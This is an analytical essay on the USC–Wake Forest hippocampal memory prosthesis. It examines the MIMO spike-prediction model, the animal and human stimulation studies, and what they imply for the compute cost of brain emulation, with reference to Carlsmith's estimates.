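# Berger and Song's hippocampal prosthesis as evidence about brain emulation and machine consciousness

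## The model and how well it predicts neurons

The hippocampal memory prosthesis is an experimental brain implant for people who have trouble forming new memories. Theodore Berger and Dong Song, biomedical engineers at the University of Southern California (USC), developed it with Robert Hampson and Sam Deadwyler of Wake Forest University. Its core is a mathematical model that predicts the firing of one group of neurons in the hippocampus from the firing of another group upstream. Stimulation designed with the model has improved memory scores in rats, monkeys and people.

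People also use the work in two larger arguments. The first is about whole brain emulation, a computer model detailed enough to reproduce what a particular brain does. If a small model can do the job of a brain region, emulation might need only modest computing power. The second is the neuron-replacement argument, which holds that consciousness would remain if surgeons swapped neurons one by one for functional equivalents. A working artificial replacement for hippocampal tissue looks like a first step towards such a swap. Both arguments depend on how closely the model matches real neurons, and over what range of conditions.

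### From CA3 to CA1

People and other mammals need the hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, to form lasting memories of events. Song (2026), in *Decoding Naturalistic Episodic Memory with Artificial Intelligence and Brain‐Machine Interface*, traces the evidence for this to a patient known as H.M., who lost the hippocampus and some neighbouring tissue. H.M. could no longer form memories of new events, though many other mental abilities survived.

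Neurons signal to one another with spikes, brief electrical pulses that are all much the same size. Their timing varies, so neuroscientists describe a neuron's activity as a spike train, the sequence of times at which it fires. *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* (Song, Harway and colleagues, 2014) describes the route that spike trains take through the hippocampus. They enter from the entorhinal cortex, pass through the dentate gyrus, then the neighbouring regions CA3 and CA1 in that order, and leave through the subiculum. The prosthesis covers the step from CA3 to CA1.

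USC Center for Neural Engineering's *Neural prosthesis for hippocampal memory function* describes a device with three parts. An array of electrodes records spikes in CA3, a chip running the model predicts how CA1 should respond, and a stimulator delivers the predicted pattern to CA1 as electrical pulses. If disease has damaged the link between the two regions, the signal can bypass the damage. The device uses live prediction, which computes the output from CA3 spikes in the current trial. A simpler method is to replay a stored pattern, a stimulation sequence derived from earlier successful trials.

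The design doesn't require anyone to know what the spikes mean. When critics asked how anyone could replace something they did not understand, Berger replied in Popular Science's *The Memory Hacker* (2007): "A repairman doesn't need to understand music to fix your broken CD player." The physician Walt Schalick objected in the same article that "modeling or even mimicking is not replacing", because even the best model of hippocampal cells leaves out some of what the brain is doing. Berger's approach uses an input-output model, which maps inputs to outputs without representing the biology in between. *A spatially discretized convolutional neural mass model for studying meso-scale spatio-temporal transformations* notes that such models take little computation and need no prior knowledge of the system, but give less insight into how it works.

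### The equations

The group calls its model MIMO, for multi-input, multi-output: many CA3 spike trains go in and several CA1 spike trains come out. In practice it is a stack of separate models, one for each CA1 neuron. Each has the form that Berger and colleagues published in 2011:

w = u(k, x) + a(h, y) + ε(σ)

The neuron fires (y = 1) when w reaches a threshold θ, and stays silent (y = 0) otherwise. The quantity w plays the part of the voltage inside the neuron just before it either fires or doesn't. It has three ingredients:

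- u(k, x) is the combined effect of the CA3 spike trains x, worked out with functions k called Volterra kernels.
- a(h, y) is the after-effect of the neuron's own earlier spikes y. A neuron that has just fired is usually harder to fire again, and the kernel h describes how that wears off.
- ε(σ) is random noise from a bell curve of width σ. It covers everything that affects the neuron and that the other two terms miss.

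A Volterra kernel gives the effect of past input spikes on the output now. Song and colleagues write the input term as

u(t) = k₀ + Σₙ Σ_τ k₁⁽ⁿ⁾(τ) xₙ(t − τ) + Σₙ Σ_τ₁ Σ_τ₂ k₂⁽ⁿ⁾(τ₁, τ₂) xₙ(t − τ₁) xₙ(t − τ₂)

Here xₙ is the spike train of the nth CA3 neuron, with a 1 wherever it fired, and k₀ is the value of u with no input. The first-order kernel k₁ gives the effect of a single spike that arrived τ ago. The second-order kernel k₂ gives the extra effect of a pair of spikes from the same neuron, beyond their separate effects. Two spikes in quick succession often have more or less than twice the effect of one, which a first-order kernel can't capture. The 2014 version leaves out triplets, as well as pairs of spikes from different CA3 neurons.

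In this example with invented numbers, an output neuron has two inputs, A and B, and a threshold of 1. A spike from A adds 0.5 in the step when it arrives, 0.3 one step later and 0.1 the step after that. If A fires in two consecutive steps, the second spike adds an extra 0.3. A spike from B subtracts 0.2 in the step when it arrives and 0.1 one step later. After the output neuron fires, its after-effect subtracts 0.6 in the next step and 0.2 in the step after that.

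| Step | A fires | B fires | u | a | u + a | Output without noise | Chance of a spike if σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | silent | 0.6% |
| 2 | yes | no | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | spike | 69% |
| 3 | yes | no | 1.2 | −0.6 | 0.6 | silent | 2.3% |
| 4 | yes | yes | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.8 | silent | 16% |
| 5 | no | no | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | silent | 0.02% |

At step 2 the neuron fires only because of the pair term; without it, u would be 0.8. At step 3 the input is stronger still, but the neuron has just fired, and the after-effect keeps it from firing again. At step 4 the spike from B makes the difference, since without it the total would be exactly 1. The last column, which takes the earlier outputs as listed, shows that with noise the model gives a probability of firing at each step instead of a yes or no. Researchers have to compare this probability with the real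 neuron.

### Fitting the kernels

Song and colleagues divided time into 2-millisecond bins and used kernels that covered the previous 2 seconds. A first-order kernel then has about 1,000 values. A second-order kernel needs a value for every pair of delays, or about 500,000. One of their rats had 26 recorded CA3 neurons, so modeling a single CA1 neuron would take about 13 million values. That is too many to estimate from the data, because a session of 100 trials, with two 4-second stretches of recording from each, contains about 800 spikes from a neuron that fires once a second.

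Laguerre functions solve most of this problem. They are a standard family of curves that cross zero a set number of times and then die away. The group writes each kernel as a weighted sum of a few of these curves and estimates only the weights. With three curves, for example, each input needs three weights for its first-order kernel and six for its second-order kernel. The 13 million values shrink to 234 weights, plus a handful for the constant and the after-effect. This method assumes that kernels are smooth and fade with time, which describes how neurons respond to input fairly well, but it would blur any sharp effect at one exact delay.

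The fitting procedure then finds the weights that make the recorded CA1 spikes most probable, subject to a penalty on the size of each kernel (a method known as group lasso). The penalty can reduce whole kernels to zero, so a CA3 neuron that doesn't help to predict a given CA1 neuron drops out of the equation for that CA1 neuron.

### Testing the predictions

The share of time bins that such a model predicts correctly is a nearly useless measure of accuracy for neurons like these, because they rarely fire. A cell that fires between 0.5 and 5 times a second is silent in 99 to 99.9 percent of 2-millisecond bins, so a model that never predicts a spike would score at least 99 percent without reproducing any of the neuron's signal.

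Song's group has mostly used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test instead, which checks the model's probabilities against the actual spikes. The test adds up the probabilities that the model gives to each bin from one actual spike to the next. If the probabilities are right, these sums follow a known distribution, and a simple formula turns them into numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test then finds the largest gap between the distribution of the numbers obtained and a perfectly even one. With 400 spikes, a model passes at the usual 95 percent confidence level if the gap stays under about 0.07. The model that never predicts a spike fails because all its sums are zero.

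A model can pass this test without predicting when individual spikes will come, because the test checks whether its probabilities are right on average. If a neuron fires at random at a steady two spikes a second, a model that gives every bin a probability of 0.004 will pass, even though it takes no account of CA3. During the test, the after-effect term also uses the neuron's real past spikes, whereas a device replacing silent cells would have to use its own predictions.

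Song and colleagues write that a perfectly predicted signal might carry no information about the memory being tested, while a less accurate prediction might still carry enough. So in 2014 they added a second check, using two rats performing a delayed nonmatch-to-sample task. In this memory test, the rat is shown either a left or a right lever, waits, and must then choose the other one. They trained a separate program, a decoder, to identify which lever the rat had pressed first, using the spikes within 2 seconds of that press.

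The decoder classified every held-out trial correctly from recorded CA3 spikes in both rats. It scored 100 percent in one rat and 91.3 percent in the other from recorded CA1 spikes, and 91 and 87.5 percent from the CA1 spikes that the model predicted, with the decoder's settings unchanged. Guessing would give about 50 percent. The model used the same MIMO coefficients for left and right trials, so it did not need the trial type as an input.

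This is the best evidence in the 2014 paper that the predictions keep information the brain could use. But the decoder recovers only one binary fact, which was already fully present in the CA3 input. The rat is also standing at the left or right lever during much of the window. Many hippocampal neurons are place cells, which fire according to where an animal is, so the decoder may be reading present position as much as memory. The exercise also doesn't quite fit the CD player analogy. A repairman can compare the output with a known standard, but Berger and Song had only recorded spikes to compare with, and they had to ask what the signals meant to find out which errors mattered.

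### Where "95 percent accuracy" comes from

A more flattering figure, 95 percent accuracy, has circulated since the project's early years. The Kurzweil Library's *Chips Coming to a Brain Near You* (2004), a summary of a Wired News story, reports that the researchers claimed it for a silicon chip that simulated a slice of rat hippocampus. The team built its slice model as a black box. They stimulated each slice with electrical impulses, "literally millions of times" according to Plus' *Maths on the brain* (2003), and recorded which input produced which output.

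Neurophile's *The Future is Today* (2006), a blogger's account of hearing Berger lecture, gives the same 95 percent figure with more detail. It attributes the figure to a third-order model that predicts CA3's output from its dentate gyrus input under random trains of stimulation. This step from the dentate gyrus to CA3 comes before the one the prosthesis covers. USC's *Multi-Scale Modeling of Hippocampal Dynamics and Neural Prostheses* describes the group's CA3 system as single-input, single-output. Neither the 2004 summary nor the blog explains how the percentage was calculated.

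The figure describes how well a model matched the response of a slice in a dish to pulses that the experimenters chose. It doesn't apply to the CA3-to-CA1 model in a live animal, where many neurons fire without those pulses while the animal performs a task. *Nonlinear dynamical model based control of in vitro hippocampal output* dates the group's first papers on live rats to 2007, and a chip carrying the CA3-to-CA1 model followed in 2012. The 95 percent confidence level of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is a separate number, and passing the test at that level doesn't mean that a model's predictions are 95 percent accurate.

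### What the model leaves out

In the 2011 rat experiments, Berger and colleagues recorded 15 to 32 neurons per animal. The 2014 recordings from two rats covered 26 and 43 neurons in CA3, and 19 and 17 in CA1, respectively. Song and colleagues cite figures of roughly 330,000 principal neurons in a rat's CA3 and 420,000 in its CA1, so the model received input from about one CA3 neuron in 10,000. CA1 also receives signals directly from the entorhinal cortex, according to the review *Advances in neuroprostheses*, but the model does not receive them.

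The noise term treats all of that missing input as random, but the input comes from other neurons, whose firing has structure. Some of that structure probably affects the kernels too. A CA3 neuron with no connection to a given CA1 neuron can still get a large kernel if it tends to fire alongside neurons that do connect. The kernels are therefore statistical summaries rather than a wiring diagram. Their shapes also differ within a single animal and session, and USC lists the reason as an open question.

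Song and colleagues argue that so small a sample works because the hippocampus encodes these particular memories redundantly, across a large share of its neurons, so almost any few dozen neurons will carry the difference between left and right. This redundancy helps a prosthesis tested on two levers, but it also means that success on the task is weak evidence about the other 99.99 percent of the input. They expect that a practical device, which would have to handle many memories, will need more recorded neurons, more stimulating electrodes and stronger models.

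### Human recordings and newer models

*Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* (Mo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews the group's later work, which fitted a sparse version of the model to recordings from people with epilepsy who had electrodes in CA3 and CA1. The sparse method cuts the number of free parameters about tenfold without loss of accuracy. In eight patients, the model passed Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests and cross-validation, in which researchers fit a model on one part of the data and test it on the rest. Fitting a full model for one patient used to take hundreds of hours on a single workstation. The group cut this to under 72 hours, about as long as a human trial allows, by splitting the job across many processors.

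A fitted model becomes less accurate over time, so Mo and colleagues advise engineers to recalibrate it every two to four weeks, using at least 100 to 500 successful memory trials each time. The drift probably comes partly from the electrodes and partly from the brain itself. Whatever the source, the equations describe a particular set of recordings for a limited period.

Recent work has moved towards decoding what the neurons represent. Song wrote in February 2026 that the MIMO model derives its stimulation from the CA3-to-CA1 transformation rather than from decoded memories, and listed small-scale recording, restricted tasks and simplified memory variables among its limits. Song proposes using modern AI methods to link large neural recordings with natural behaviour. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, published in July 2025, is a step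 in that direction. It studied 24 patients with epilepsy and reports that fine spike timing matters more than average firing rate for encoding the category of a remembered image. Mo and colleagues also highlight its finding that CA3 and CA1 carried largely the same information about category. If so, a model can pass the right category from CA3 to its predicted CA1 spikes while capturing rather little of what CA1 does with its input.

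## Memory experiments in rats, monkeys and people

Predicting CA1's spikes only requires listening to the brain. The USC and Wake Forest teams went further and sent the model's output back into the hippocampus as electrical pulses. Reviews and press reports often treat the results as a single achievement, but they bear on separate claims:

- Prediction means that the model's output matches what CA1 does, or forecasts whether the animal will remember.
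- Facilitation means that stimulating CA1 with patterns from the model improves memory while the hippocampus is still doing its own work.
- Replacement means that the path from CA3 to CA1 is out of action and the model carries the signals across instead.

Replacement is by far the hardest to show. CA3 has to fire normally, something has to block the path from CA3 to CA1, and the model has to predict CA1's firing from live CA3 activity. If the equipment replays a stored pattern instead, any information it delivers to CA1 about the trial hasn't come from CA3.

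### Rats with a working hippocampus

Berger and colleagues published the central rat study in 2011. Their rats performed the delayed nonmatch-to-sample task, which *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* (Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues, 2013) describes in detail. The rat presses one lever, then must poke its nose at a sensor on the opposite wall until a delay of 1 to 30 seconds ends. It earns a drink of water if it then presses the other lever. Trained rats do steadily worse as the delay gets longer.

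The team first tested the model's predictions without stimulation. While the rat pressed the first lever, a computer ran the model on its CA3 spikes and classed the predicted CA1 pattern as strong (the kind that went with correct choices) or weak (the kind that went with errors). It then lengthened or shortened the delay on that trial. Deadwyler and colleagues report that, after a strong pattern, 15 rats did significantly better at delays of 40 to 60 seconds than on ordinary trials with the same delays. After a weak pattern, they did worse than usual. When the researchers scrambled the model's coefficients, the rats did no better on the trials it picked out than on others.

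This is a good result for live prediction, and in one way a more demanding test than the statistical ones, because the forecast was of what the rat would do up to a minute later. But it was only a forecast of success or failure. The pattern may not itself be the memory, because an alert rat might both produce strong patterns and remember better.

In 23 rats, the team waited for weakly encoded trials and, as the rat pressed the lever, stimulated CA1 with a pattern associated with strong encoding. The rats then chose correctly more often. Scrambled patterns had no significant effect, and patterns for the opposite lever made performance worse. The original pattern had no effect when delivered three seconds late, so the benefit didn't come from electric current alone. The opposite-lever result is the strongest of these controls because it suggests that the pattern carried information about which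 lever the rat had pressed.

But an accurate model of CA1 would have produced a weak pattern on those trials, because CA3's input would normally lead to one. The device helped by overriding the natural signal with a better one, which is a form of facilitation that departs from faithful emulation.

Some of the benefit also outlasted the stimulation. Deadwyler and colleagues gave five rats 25 to 30 stimulated trials per session for 15 sessions. The rats' scores rose over time on both the stimulated and unstimulated trials in those sessions, compared with equally trained rats that never received stimulation. After stimulation sessions, a test pulse in CA3 evoked a stronger excitatory response in CA1 than it had before. The stimulation seems to have strengthened the natural connection, which is different from substituting for it.

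### The drug experiment

The description of the prosthesis as a "replacement" rests largely on five rats in the 2011 study. They received MK801, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, through which hippocampal neurons receive part of their input. The drug disrupted hippocampal signalling, and live predictions from CA3 were unavailable, so the team replayed stored patterns instead. The rats' performance rose but stayed slightly below normal.

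Left-lever and right-lever patterns differ, so the equipment had to select the one that matched the lever on each trial. It could do this because it controlled the levers, which means the information about which lever had come out reached CA1 from the apparatus, not from CA3. The experiment does support the output half of a replacement, since the rest of the brain could use an artificial CA1 pattern even when the hippocampus was working badly.

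Berger, Song and colleagues make a stronger-sounding claim in *A Hippocampal Cognitive Prosthesis* (2012). According to their abstract, rats failed the task when CA1 was blocked, and stimulation based on the model's predictions restored their performance. They also report that the model can predict CA1 activity live, on single trials, but the abstract doesn't state that the restoring stimulation came from CA3 spikes in the same trial. A year later, Deadwyler and colleagues cited the 2011 study as the basis for activating CA1 when inputs from CA3 were "no longer operative", which fits replaying a stored pattern better than computing one live from CA3 activity.

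*Memory Prosthesis*, a 2019 review by Cutsuridis, describes a chip that bridged "chemically lesioned" connections between CA3 and CA1. It gives a success rate above 90 percent with the chip and below 50 percent for a lesioned rat without it. This doesn't match the 2011 experiment, in which a drug impaired the tissue and no signal crossed from CA3. The 2012 abstract also presents the chip as an outline design. The figure below 50 percent is odd too, since a rat that had forgotten the lever would score about 50 percent by guessing.

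The group has come closer to the live version in slices of hippocampus, where memory can't be tested. *Nonlinear dynamical model based control of in vitro hippocampal output* describes a way to bypass CA3. One model uses activity in the dentate gyrus, which sends input to CA3, to predict how CA1 should respond. A second model, of CA1 itself, is run in reverse to calculate the pulses that would produce that response. The second step matters because a pulse from an electrode isn't the same as a spike in one chosen neuron. In the rat experiments, the team turned predicted spikes into pulses and adjusted only the strength of the current.

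None of these papers clearly reports a successful live bridge in a behaving animal, which I would expect to be the main result of any paper that reported it.

 The later studies left the natural connection between CA3 and CA1 in place, so they could not have tested replacement in this sense.

### From one rat to another

In a 2013 study, Deadwyler and colleagues used one rat's hippocampus to drive another's. Five recipient rats had learned the lever routine but had never faced a delay of more than about three seconds. Six fully trained donor rats worked in a separate chamber, where the same lever came out at the same time. When the model predicted a strong CA1 pattern from a donor's CA3 activity, the computer sent that pattern to the recipient's CA1. The recipient then faced a delay of 8, 12 or 16 seconds.

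Recipients did significantly better on these trials than on unstimulated trials with the same delays, though not as well as fully trained rats. Scrambled patterns, late patterns and patterns derived from the recipient's own hippocampus didn't help. The researchers call the improvement the transfer of a memory code. They point out that the pulses can't simply have triggered a movement, because they came up to 16 seconds before the choice.

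The predictions here were live, but the recipient had pressed the lever itself and its own hippocampus was intact, so the stimulation only had to help it remember which lever had come out. The two rats' neurons also don't correspond one to one. The team matched electrodes by position, at intervals of 0.2 millimetres, so a fairly coarse pattern seems to be enough to distinguish left from right. The improvement in memory is striking, but it is weak evidence that the model reproduces what particular neurons do.

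### Monkeys

Hampson and colleagues then applied the method to monkeys, in the prefrontal cortex in 2012 and in the hippocampus in 2013. The monkeys performed a delayed match-to-sample task, in which they saw an item, waited, and had to pick the same item from several. Both studies reported better performance with stimulation. The prefrontal study concerned signals between layers of the cortex, so it isn't direct evidence about whether a model can replace the step from CA3 to CA1.

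*Distributed encoding of spatial and object categories in primate hippocampal microcircuits* describes the set-up. Electrodes recorded activity in CA3, the model used it to predict the CA1 pattern in real time, and a stimulator delivered that pattern to CA1 while the monkey viewed the sample. The natural path to CA1 was still working. The monkey results therefore extend the evidence for facilitation to a brain closer to ours, but add nothing to the rat evidence on replacement.

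### The first human study

Hampson, Song and colleagues reported the first human results in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2018). The study had eight patients, according to Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018). All had epilepsy, and doctors had already implanted electrodes in their brains to find the source of their seizures.

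The patients saw an image, waited while the screen went blank, and then picked the image out of four or five. Stimulating CA1 while they viewed the first image improved their performance by 37 percent. In a second test, they had to recognise photographs up to 75 minutes later, and stimulation improved performance by 35 percent. Both gains are relative to trials without stimulation, so a rise from 60 to 81 percent correct would count as 35 percent. The team also tried random stimulation patterns, which left scores the same or lower.

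Accounts differ on whether the stimulation patterns were generated live. Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center says that the team built a code from recordings of correct responses and "played back that code". Physics World's *Neural prosthetic aims to boost memory* describes the stimulation as happening in real time, as does a follow-up by Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), whose title also begins *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*. The follow-up adds that the team had to find the same neurons again on the day of stimulation to use the MIMO model, but not to use fixed patterns. That requirement makes sense only if the model used the neurons' current spikes as input, so live prediction is more likely.

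The patients' own hippocampi were working throughout the experiments. Hampson said the aim was to supply correct patterns "not as a replacement for innate memory function, but as a boost to it".

### The memory decoding model

The group has since tested a simpler method, the memory decoding model, which, unlike the MIMO model, takes account of what the patient is looking at. It uses spikes from both CA3 and CA1 in the four seconds around the patient's response to an image to learn which neurons and times best indicate the image's category: animal, building, plant, tool or vehicle.

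The team then derives a pattern of pulses for each category and removes whatever the categories have in common. For each patient, the equipment stores one fixed pattern per category and delivers it when an image of that kind appears. The method could be useful in a treatment, but it can't show that a model has taken over CA3's signals to CA1, because the equipment doesn't need to compute anything from CA3 during the trial.

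Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, compared the two models in 24 people with epilepsy, some of whom also had a history of head injury. A third of the trials used a pattern from the model, a third a control pattern and a third no stimulation. The control was a random pattern for the MIMO model and a pattern for the wrong category for the decoding model. The patients took a recognition test at least 15 minutes later, with these average scores:

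| Model | Memory before the study | No stimulation | Model's pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMO | impaired | 54.9% | 73.1% | 40.3% |
| MIMO | normal | 77.1% | 88.2% | 73.3% |
| Decoding | impaired | 65.2% | 77.8% | 63.7% |
| Decoding | normal | 71.4% | 80.9% | 73.9% |

Both models helped, and people with impaired memory gained more. Roeder and colleagues conclude that MIMO stimulation works better than the decoding model, but their data support this only weakly. Most patients received only one model, so the groups differ in other ways, and the overall statistical test showed no significant effect of model type (p = 0.70). The researchers also left out the building category, on which the decoding model had always made performance worse, and this makes the decoding model look better than it otherwise would. The number of patients who received each model is also uncertain,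 because the text implies 13 for MIMO and 15 for decoding, while the results add up to 11 and 19.

They also leave it unclear whether the predictions were made live. They describe MIMO patterns that match a prediction from continuous CA3 input, but they also describe a "preprogrammed" script that controlled the stimulation.

In the 2024 study, Roeder and colleagues examined the decoding model more closely in 14 patients at three hospitals, with mixed results. They compared stimulated and unstimulated trials for 67 combinations of patient and category. When the stimulation pattern matched the category, recognition improved significantly in nine combinations and got worse in five. When the pattern was for the wrong category, recognition improved in seven and got worse in nine. Averaged over categories, three patients improved significantly and four got worse.

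Six of the patients had impaired memory and received stimulation on both sides of the brain, and all nine improvements came from five of those six. This may indicate who would benefit, but each comparison used only six or seven matching trials. The researchers estimated the statistical power at about 10 percent, so a test would miss a real effect about nine times out of ten. Effects that reach significance in such small samples also tend to be exaggerated.

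The wrong pattern made the rats perform worse, but in the patients a pattern for the wrong category sometimes helped, which is a problem for the idea that these patterns write particular memories. Roeder and colleagues accept that the patterns are less specific than they intended. They leave open whether stimulation writes a memory code or reinforces one already there.

### Clinical work in 2025 and 2026

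In a recent review, Mo and colleagues count the MIMO model among the most successful uses of hippocampal research in prosthetics, but another recent review, *Advances in neuroprostheses*, calls current approaches to memory implants "still largely exploratory". The human studies took place during patients' hospital stays for epilepsy monitoring, with electrodes that surgeons later removed, so the studies can't show how a permanent implant would perform in daily life.

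The same collaboration ran all three human studies. The 2022 study drew on the same pool of patients as the 2018 one, and 12 of the 14 patients in the 2024 study also appear in the 2022 list. The studies are therefore not independent replications of one another.

Other groups have stimulated memory regions by different methods, with conflicting results. Cutsuridis reviews work by Ezzyat and colleagues, who trained a classifier on brain recordings from 25 patients and improved word recall by stimulating when the classifier detected poor memory function. Jacobs and colleagues found that steady stimulation at 50 pulses a second disrupted memory. These studies are relevant to whether stimulation can help and how much its timing matters, but they don't test stimulation patterns predicted from CA3 activity.

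Treating the people who most need a prosthesis also poses a practical problem, because both models learn from recordings of a patient's own successful memories. Roeder and colleagues noted in 2022 that this may not be enough if memory has already failed before anyone can record normal activity. One possible solution is to use patterns from someone else, as in the donor rats. The team said in 2024 that it planned to test whether patterns from one patient work in another.

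## What the prosthesis shows about the cost of emulating a brain

The argument that emulating a brain would take little computation starts from the simplicity of the MIMO model. The model has no ion channels, neurotransmitters or genes, only a few hundred coefficients for each CA1 neuron, yet stimulation designed with it helps people remember. If the rest of the brain can be modeled this simply, a computer could perform the brain's functions without simulating any molecules, and it might not need to be very large.

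The device improved memory scores without copying whatever the molecules in CA1 are doing. But it was assisting living tissue, which supplied all the molecular detail. The hippocampus also changes its connections with experience, while the coefficients in the device's model stay fixed until researchers refit them. An emulation would have to reproduce those changes in connections, and the brain probably uses a lot of intricate molecular machinery to make them.

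### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, tried to estimate how much computing power is enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can do. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, wanted the answer to help it forecast when AI systems might match people. Carlsmith measured computing power in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per second.

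Matching what a brain can do is easier than emulating one, because a machine could do the same tasks in a different way. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, compares estimating the computing power needed to match a brain to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge, but not the fewest that would work. Emulating a brain is more like copying that particular bridge.

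Carlsmith relies most on what the report calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the cost of modeling the brain's signals:

- Synapses, the connections between neurons: 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 operations per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
- Decisions to fire: 10¹¹ neurons × 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s each = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith estimates that learning needs a similar or smaller amount of computation and guesses that other kinds of signaling add little, so the overall range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ at under 10 percent. In 2020, a graphics chip costing about $10,000 could perform 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

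The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job machines can already do, estimates how much computation that job takes, and scales up. Carlsmith's functional estimates focus on the retina and the visual cortex, although the prosthesis looks like an obvious candidate. Carlsmith lists the MIMO model under the mechanistic method, in one of 17 rows in a table of attempts to predict what neurons do. The row cites a 2007 paper by Song and colleagues and quotes the 95 percent figure, which doesn't apply to the step from CA3 to CA1.

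Carlsmith doesn't give the table much weight anyway. Many of its tests used slices of tissue, or current injected straight into the cell body, which skips whatever happens in the dendrites (the branches where most inputs arrive). Researchers have an incentive to present their results well, and models that did much worse wouldn't have been included. Carlsmith also points out that someone could predict the volume and turn-taking of a conversation without being able to produce a meaningful sentence, and a neuron model with some predictive success could be missing just as much.

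The successes may also not generalise, if simple models work in some circuits only because those circuits are simple. Carlsmith suggests a less worrying explanation, that researchers started with sensory and motor circuits because their inputs and outputs are easier to measure. The hippocampus is far from the senses, so a thorough success there would be stronger evidence than another one in the retina. The prosthesis isn't a thorough success, since it involved only a few dozen neurons and a choice between two levers.

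### Song's view

Song was one of the experts Carlsmith consulted. Open Philanthropy's notes from September 2019, *A conversation with Professor Dong Song*, record his view, which is favorable to emulation but not to the MIMO model as a way of doing it.

Song argues that neurons communicate through spikes, so what happens inside a neuron affects others only through the spikes it sends. A model that reproduces each neuron's response to incoming spikes, with the right local and long-range connections, should therefore reproduce most brain function. On this view, human-level intelligence doesn't require a model of quantum effects or ion channels, or even the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents that produce a spike. Song notes that many different combinations of ion channels produce the same behaviour, which suggests that simpler equations could replace them.

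But Song thinks that some simplified neurons, including those in the MIMO model and the Izhikevich model, are probably not enough. The Izhikevich model is a spiking neuron model that takes little compute, and Carlsmith treats it as a decent default and uses it to estimate about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. According to the notes, Song would find the overall view hard to prove, and effects such as electric fields between neurons may also matter.

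The prosthesis's co-developer agrees that emulation can leave out the molecules, but bases this mainly on an argument about how neurons communicate, and expects emulation to need a richer model than the one in the device. I think this is a serious problem for anyone who cites the prosthesis as proof that simple models suffice.

### What the model would cost to run

Carlsmith doesn't calculate how much compute the MIMO model would need, but the model's equations are enough for a rough estimate. The figures here are my own illustration, not published measurements.

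Suppose that a CA1 neuron has 16 recorded inputs and the model uses three Laguerre functions for each. The computer then keeps 48 running values. Unlike the 2014 version, suppose also that the model allows for pairs of spikes from different inputs. It has these coefficients:

- 48 for the values themselves
- 48 × 49 / 2 = 1,176 for pairs of values, including each value paired with itself
- 3 for the after-effect of the neuron's own spikes
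- 1 constant

That makes 1,228 coefficients. Each takes one multiplication and one addition, and 2-millisecond bins give 500 steps a second, so the computation takes 1,228 × 2 × 500, or about 1.2 million FLOP/s. Computing the products for the pairs would add about 50%.

Carlsmith estimates that simulating an Izhikevich neuron takes about 10,000 FLOP/s and a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron about 1,000,000. So the prosthesis's model needs slightly more computation per neuron than a Hodgkin-Huxley model, even though it is supposed to show that emulation can skip the biophysics. It is simple in that nobody has to know what is inside the cell.

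It also has very few inputs. A real neuron has roughly 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, and the number of pairs of inputs grows with the square of the number of inputs. The table extends the same arithmetic to larger neurons, counting each synapse as a separate input, and multiplies by 10¹¹ neurons for a whole brain.

| Inputs per neuron | Pairs included | Coefficients | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a brain |
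|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | same input only | 148 | 150,000 | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| 16 | all | 1,228 | 1.2 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 1,000 | all | 4.5 million | 4.5 billion | 4.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 10,000 | same input only | 90,000 | 90 million | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10,000 | all | 450 million | 450 billion | 4.5 × 10²² |
| 10,000, summed into 100 branches | all pairs of branches | 55,000 | 55 million | 5.5 × 10¹⁸ |

Setting most coefficients to zero, as in the sparse version for human recordings, can greatly reduce these numbers. That version's tenfold reduction would still leave the number in the fifth row too large, but the reduction could be much greater in a neuron with more inputs. If each input interacts with only a fixed number of others, the number of pairs grows in proportion to the number of inputs rather than its square.

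There is some anatomical reason to expect this, because dendrites form a tree and inputs on separate branches have limited contact with each other. Carlsmith credits Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, with the argument that this limited contact caps the amount of computation needed to reproduce whatever dendrites compute. The last row of the table shows the effect of adding up the inputs on each branch before looking for pairs.

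The model also performs its calculations at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived, while Carlsmith's estimate for synapses counts only the computation triggered by spikes. A more efficient program could avoid some of the extra computation. But the estimates in the table differ by a factor of about three million, and we can't tell from the prosthesis experiments which row is right, because they never recorded more than a small sample of a neuron's inputs.

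### How complicated is one neuron?

Simulations give researchers access to all of a neuron's inputs. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) trained artificial networks to copy a detailed computer model of one large neuron from the cortex, millisecond by millisecond. This took five to eight layers. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the model (which MK801 blocked in the rat drug experiment), one hidden layer was enough.

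Using an earlier version of this work, Carlsmith estimated that the seven-layer network would take about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for a brain, which is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range. Carlsmith called the result suggestive but gave it limited weight, partly because a smaller network might do the same job.

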